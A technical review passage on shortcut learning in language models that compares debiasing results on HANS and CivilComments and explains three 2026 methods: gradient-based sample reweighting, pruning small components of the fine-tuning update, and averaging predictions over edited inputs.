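According to the survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), debiased BERT-base models consistently score below 70% on HANS. Even Ghaddar and colleagues' 71.2% is lower than RoBERTa-base's score without debiasing (first table). Changing the model is easier for someone who only wants a better HANS score.

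Debiasing can still bring further gains. The next table shows results for different models. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. Its score is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each pairing of a label with one of eight demographic identities.

| Source | Model | Test | Ordinary | Best debiased | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravuru and Srivastava | BERT-base | HANS | 52.4 | 65.0 | 12.6 |
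| Ravuru and Srivastava | RoBERTa-base | HANS | 74.5 | 78.6 | 4.1 |
| *Generating Data* | RoBERTa-large | HANS | 75.7 | 78.7 | 2.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | HANS | 69.6 | 73.1 | 3.5 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | HANS | 72.2 | 74.7 | 2.5 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | BERT-base | CivilComments | 59.0 | 71.8 | 12.9 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | RoBERTa-base | CivilComments | 55.7 | 72.1 | 16.5 |

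Ravuru and Srivastava offer the cleanest comparison because they applied the same methods to BERT and RoBERTa. The best method on HANS, product of experts with extra weights to balance patterns and labels, removed 26% of BERT's errors but only 16% of RoBERTa's, so RoBERTa's smaller gain isn't just due to having fewer errors to fix.

On CivilComments, ordinary RoBERTa did worse than BERT and gained more from debiasing. Better pre-training seems to reduce reliance on word overlap but not on the link between demographic identities and toxicity, so the need for debiasing depends on the shortcut.

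Their intervention test also suggests that DBR might have less to remove from RoBERTa. Three negation-type cues that changed BERT's predictions had no clear effect on RoBERTa's, and the words that DBR most strongly linked to contradiction were all negations.

*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports the RoBERTa-large result, which comes from training on generated data with weaker shortcuts. The 2.9-point gain is about the size of the standard deviation between runs (2.8 for ordinary training). It is also smaller than the gap between the ordinary-training baseline and the 80–82% that Bhargava and colleagues got from the same model.

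In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned much larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a small part of MNLI. The models scored 92–93% on MNLI but classified only 39% and 45% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS correctly. The researchers then added two terms to the loss. One rewards the correct answer when the input begins with good advice about the task, and the other discourages the correct answer when the input begins with a misleading rule. Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs rose to 47.5% and 50.3%.

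These scores don't show that larger models rely on overlap more than RoBERTa does. A random sample of 10,000 MNLI pairs would contain only about seven of McCoy and colleagues' counterexamples. Gao and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. When Bhargava and colleagues tried a related technique on RoBERTa-large, the model scored 4 points lower on HANS than with full fine-tuning.

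Prompted models aren't fine-tuned on MNLI, so they don't learn its shortcuts that way, but they may still use incomplete evidence. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removes all the nouns and measures how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remains. On MNLI, fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72%, GPT-4o 56% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset, RoBERTa kept 19% and GPT-4o 48%. Neither kind of model consistently depends less on the remaining words, some of which may be genuine evidence.

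### Three approaches from 2026

**Gradients of training samples.** Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for shortcut samples in the gradient each sample produces. They compute its alignment $A$, the cosine similarity with the average gradient on validation data where the shortcut doesn't determine the answer. They also compute $R$, the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning steps. With their settings, a sample's score and weight are

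$$S=\max(0,\,0.3-A)+\max(0,\,R-0.5),\qquad w=e^{-3S}$$

A sample with $A=0.1$ and $R=0.8$ has a score of 0.5 and keeps 22% of its weight. The method also changes the direction of the update by halving the answer's part of the gradient when $R$ is high and removing the component along the validation gradient when $A$ is low. Removing that component is questionable for samples with $A$ between 0 and 0.3, because the component would have reduced the validation loss.

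The researchers tested reweighting and gradient changes together on three artificial tasks, such as deciding whether two numbers add up to at least 10 when the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. On items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy rose from 19.4% to 87.9%. It reached 40.1% with reweighting alone and 40.5% with gradient changes alone.

The model had only 3.2 million parameters, fewer than TinyBERT, although the paper's title refers to BERT. The method also needs validation data that follows the true rule, which here meant 500 samples per task. The listed baselines don't include a model trained directly on those samples.

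**The tail of the fine-tuning update.** Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the weights after ordinary fine-tuning. They subtract each original weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and split the difference by singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple components ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

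They then keep only the largest components and add them back to the original weights. They tested three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and the Quora pairs. The accuracy gap between samples that do and don't fit the shortcut shrank by 23% to 68% in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Results were best when they kept 5% to 20% of the components. Keeping random components worked less well.

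Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning stores the task mainly in the large components of the update and shortcuts in the small ones. But removing most of the update also moves the model back towards its original weights, which they acknowledge could explain part of the effect. They chose how much of the update to keep by measuring the gap on the evaluation data. The editing itself needs no labels, but someone who doesn't know which samples fit the shortcut couldn't make that choice.

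**Averaging over edited inputs.** Matton and colleagues leave the model unchanged. For each test input, another model or a simple rule writes one version for every possible value $s$ of a known shortcut, and the method averages the predictions:

$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s\,p(x_s)$$

In the earlier example, a shortcut word raised a probability from 40% to 67%. Without the word, the model predicts 34%. Averaging the two predictions equally gives about 50%, whether or not the original text contained the word. This is too high, but the researchers prove that, under their assumptions, averaging with fixed weights still ranks all inputs in the same order as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut.

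They tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a maths solution was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion. In the other, it told attorneys from paralegals, and the shortcut was gender. They fine-tuned the models on data with a strong shortcut and reversed the correlation at test time. The table gives AUC for telling the two labels apart. The fine-tuned rows are for models trained on the label only.

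| Training and prediction | Maths | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, original input | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuned, equal average | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data, original input | 0.791 | 0.945 |
| No fine-tuning, original input | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| No fine-tuning, equal average | 0.609 | 0.792 |

The fourth row shows that prompted models can depend heavily on a shortcut without any fine-tuning on the task. Averaging helps a great deal, but only when someone has identified the shortcut and can edit it. An opinion at the end of a maths problem is easy to change, but word overlap is harder because changing it often changes what the sentences mean.

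The three approaches differ from DBR in where they act and what they need:

| Method | Acts on | Retraining | Other requirements | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard or soft masking | Words, during training | Yes | Labeled training data | 110 million parameters |
| Cao and colleagues | Samples and their gradients | Yes | Validation data that follows the true rule | 3.2 million |
| Sun and Troitskii | Weights | None after fine-tuning | Original and fine-tuned weights | 7 billion |
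| Matton and colleagues | Predictions, using edited inputs | No | A known shortcut and a way to edit it | 12 billion |

### Which parts of masking would transfer?

Attribution transfers most easily. Integrated gradients works on any network whose gradients are available, and Harkare and colleagues have already used attribution to choose tokens in RoBERTa. For a model that generates text, the method could score each input token by its effect on the probability of the word "contradiction". But an 8-billion-parameter model is about 70 times the size of BERT-base, so the millions of gradient calculations for MNLI would take far more compute. Companies that offer a model only as an online service usually don't provide its gradients.

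The consistency penalty also transfers if the task still has a fixed set of labels. The training program could rescale the probabilities of the three label words to add up to one and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence as before.

Open-ended answers are harder to handle because two correct answers may use different words, and comparing them word by word would penalize harmless differences. Feeding the model the same reference answer in both cases would avoid this, but the first words of the answer might reveal the rest and hide the effect of the mask. Soft masking is also hard to apply because it calculates the shortcut degree from a small classifier's probabilities for a fixed set of labels, which open-ended answers don't have.

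RoBERTa and ALBERT have a MASK token, but models such as Llama and Qwen normally don't, because they are pre-trained to predict the next word. Deleting a word can be worse than masking it, because losing a "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and the penalty would train the model to treat the two versions alike. A placeholder would show that something is missing, though the model would have to learn what it means during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues plan to try replacing shortcut tokens with other words, which could also change a sentence's meaning.

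A model that is only prompted has no training stage in which to apply a penalty. For such a model, the nearest equivalent to hard masking is a variant of Matton and colleagues' method that removes the shortcut from the input and uses the single resulting prediction. On the maths task, without fine-tuning, this variant had an AUC of 0.619, about the same as the 0.609 from averaging.
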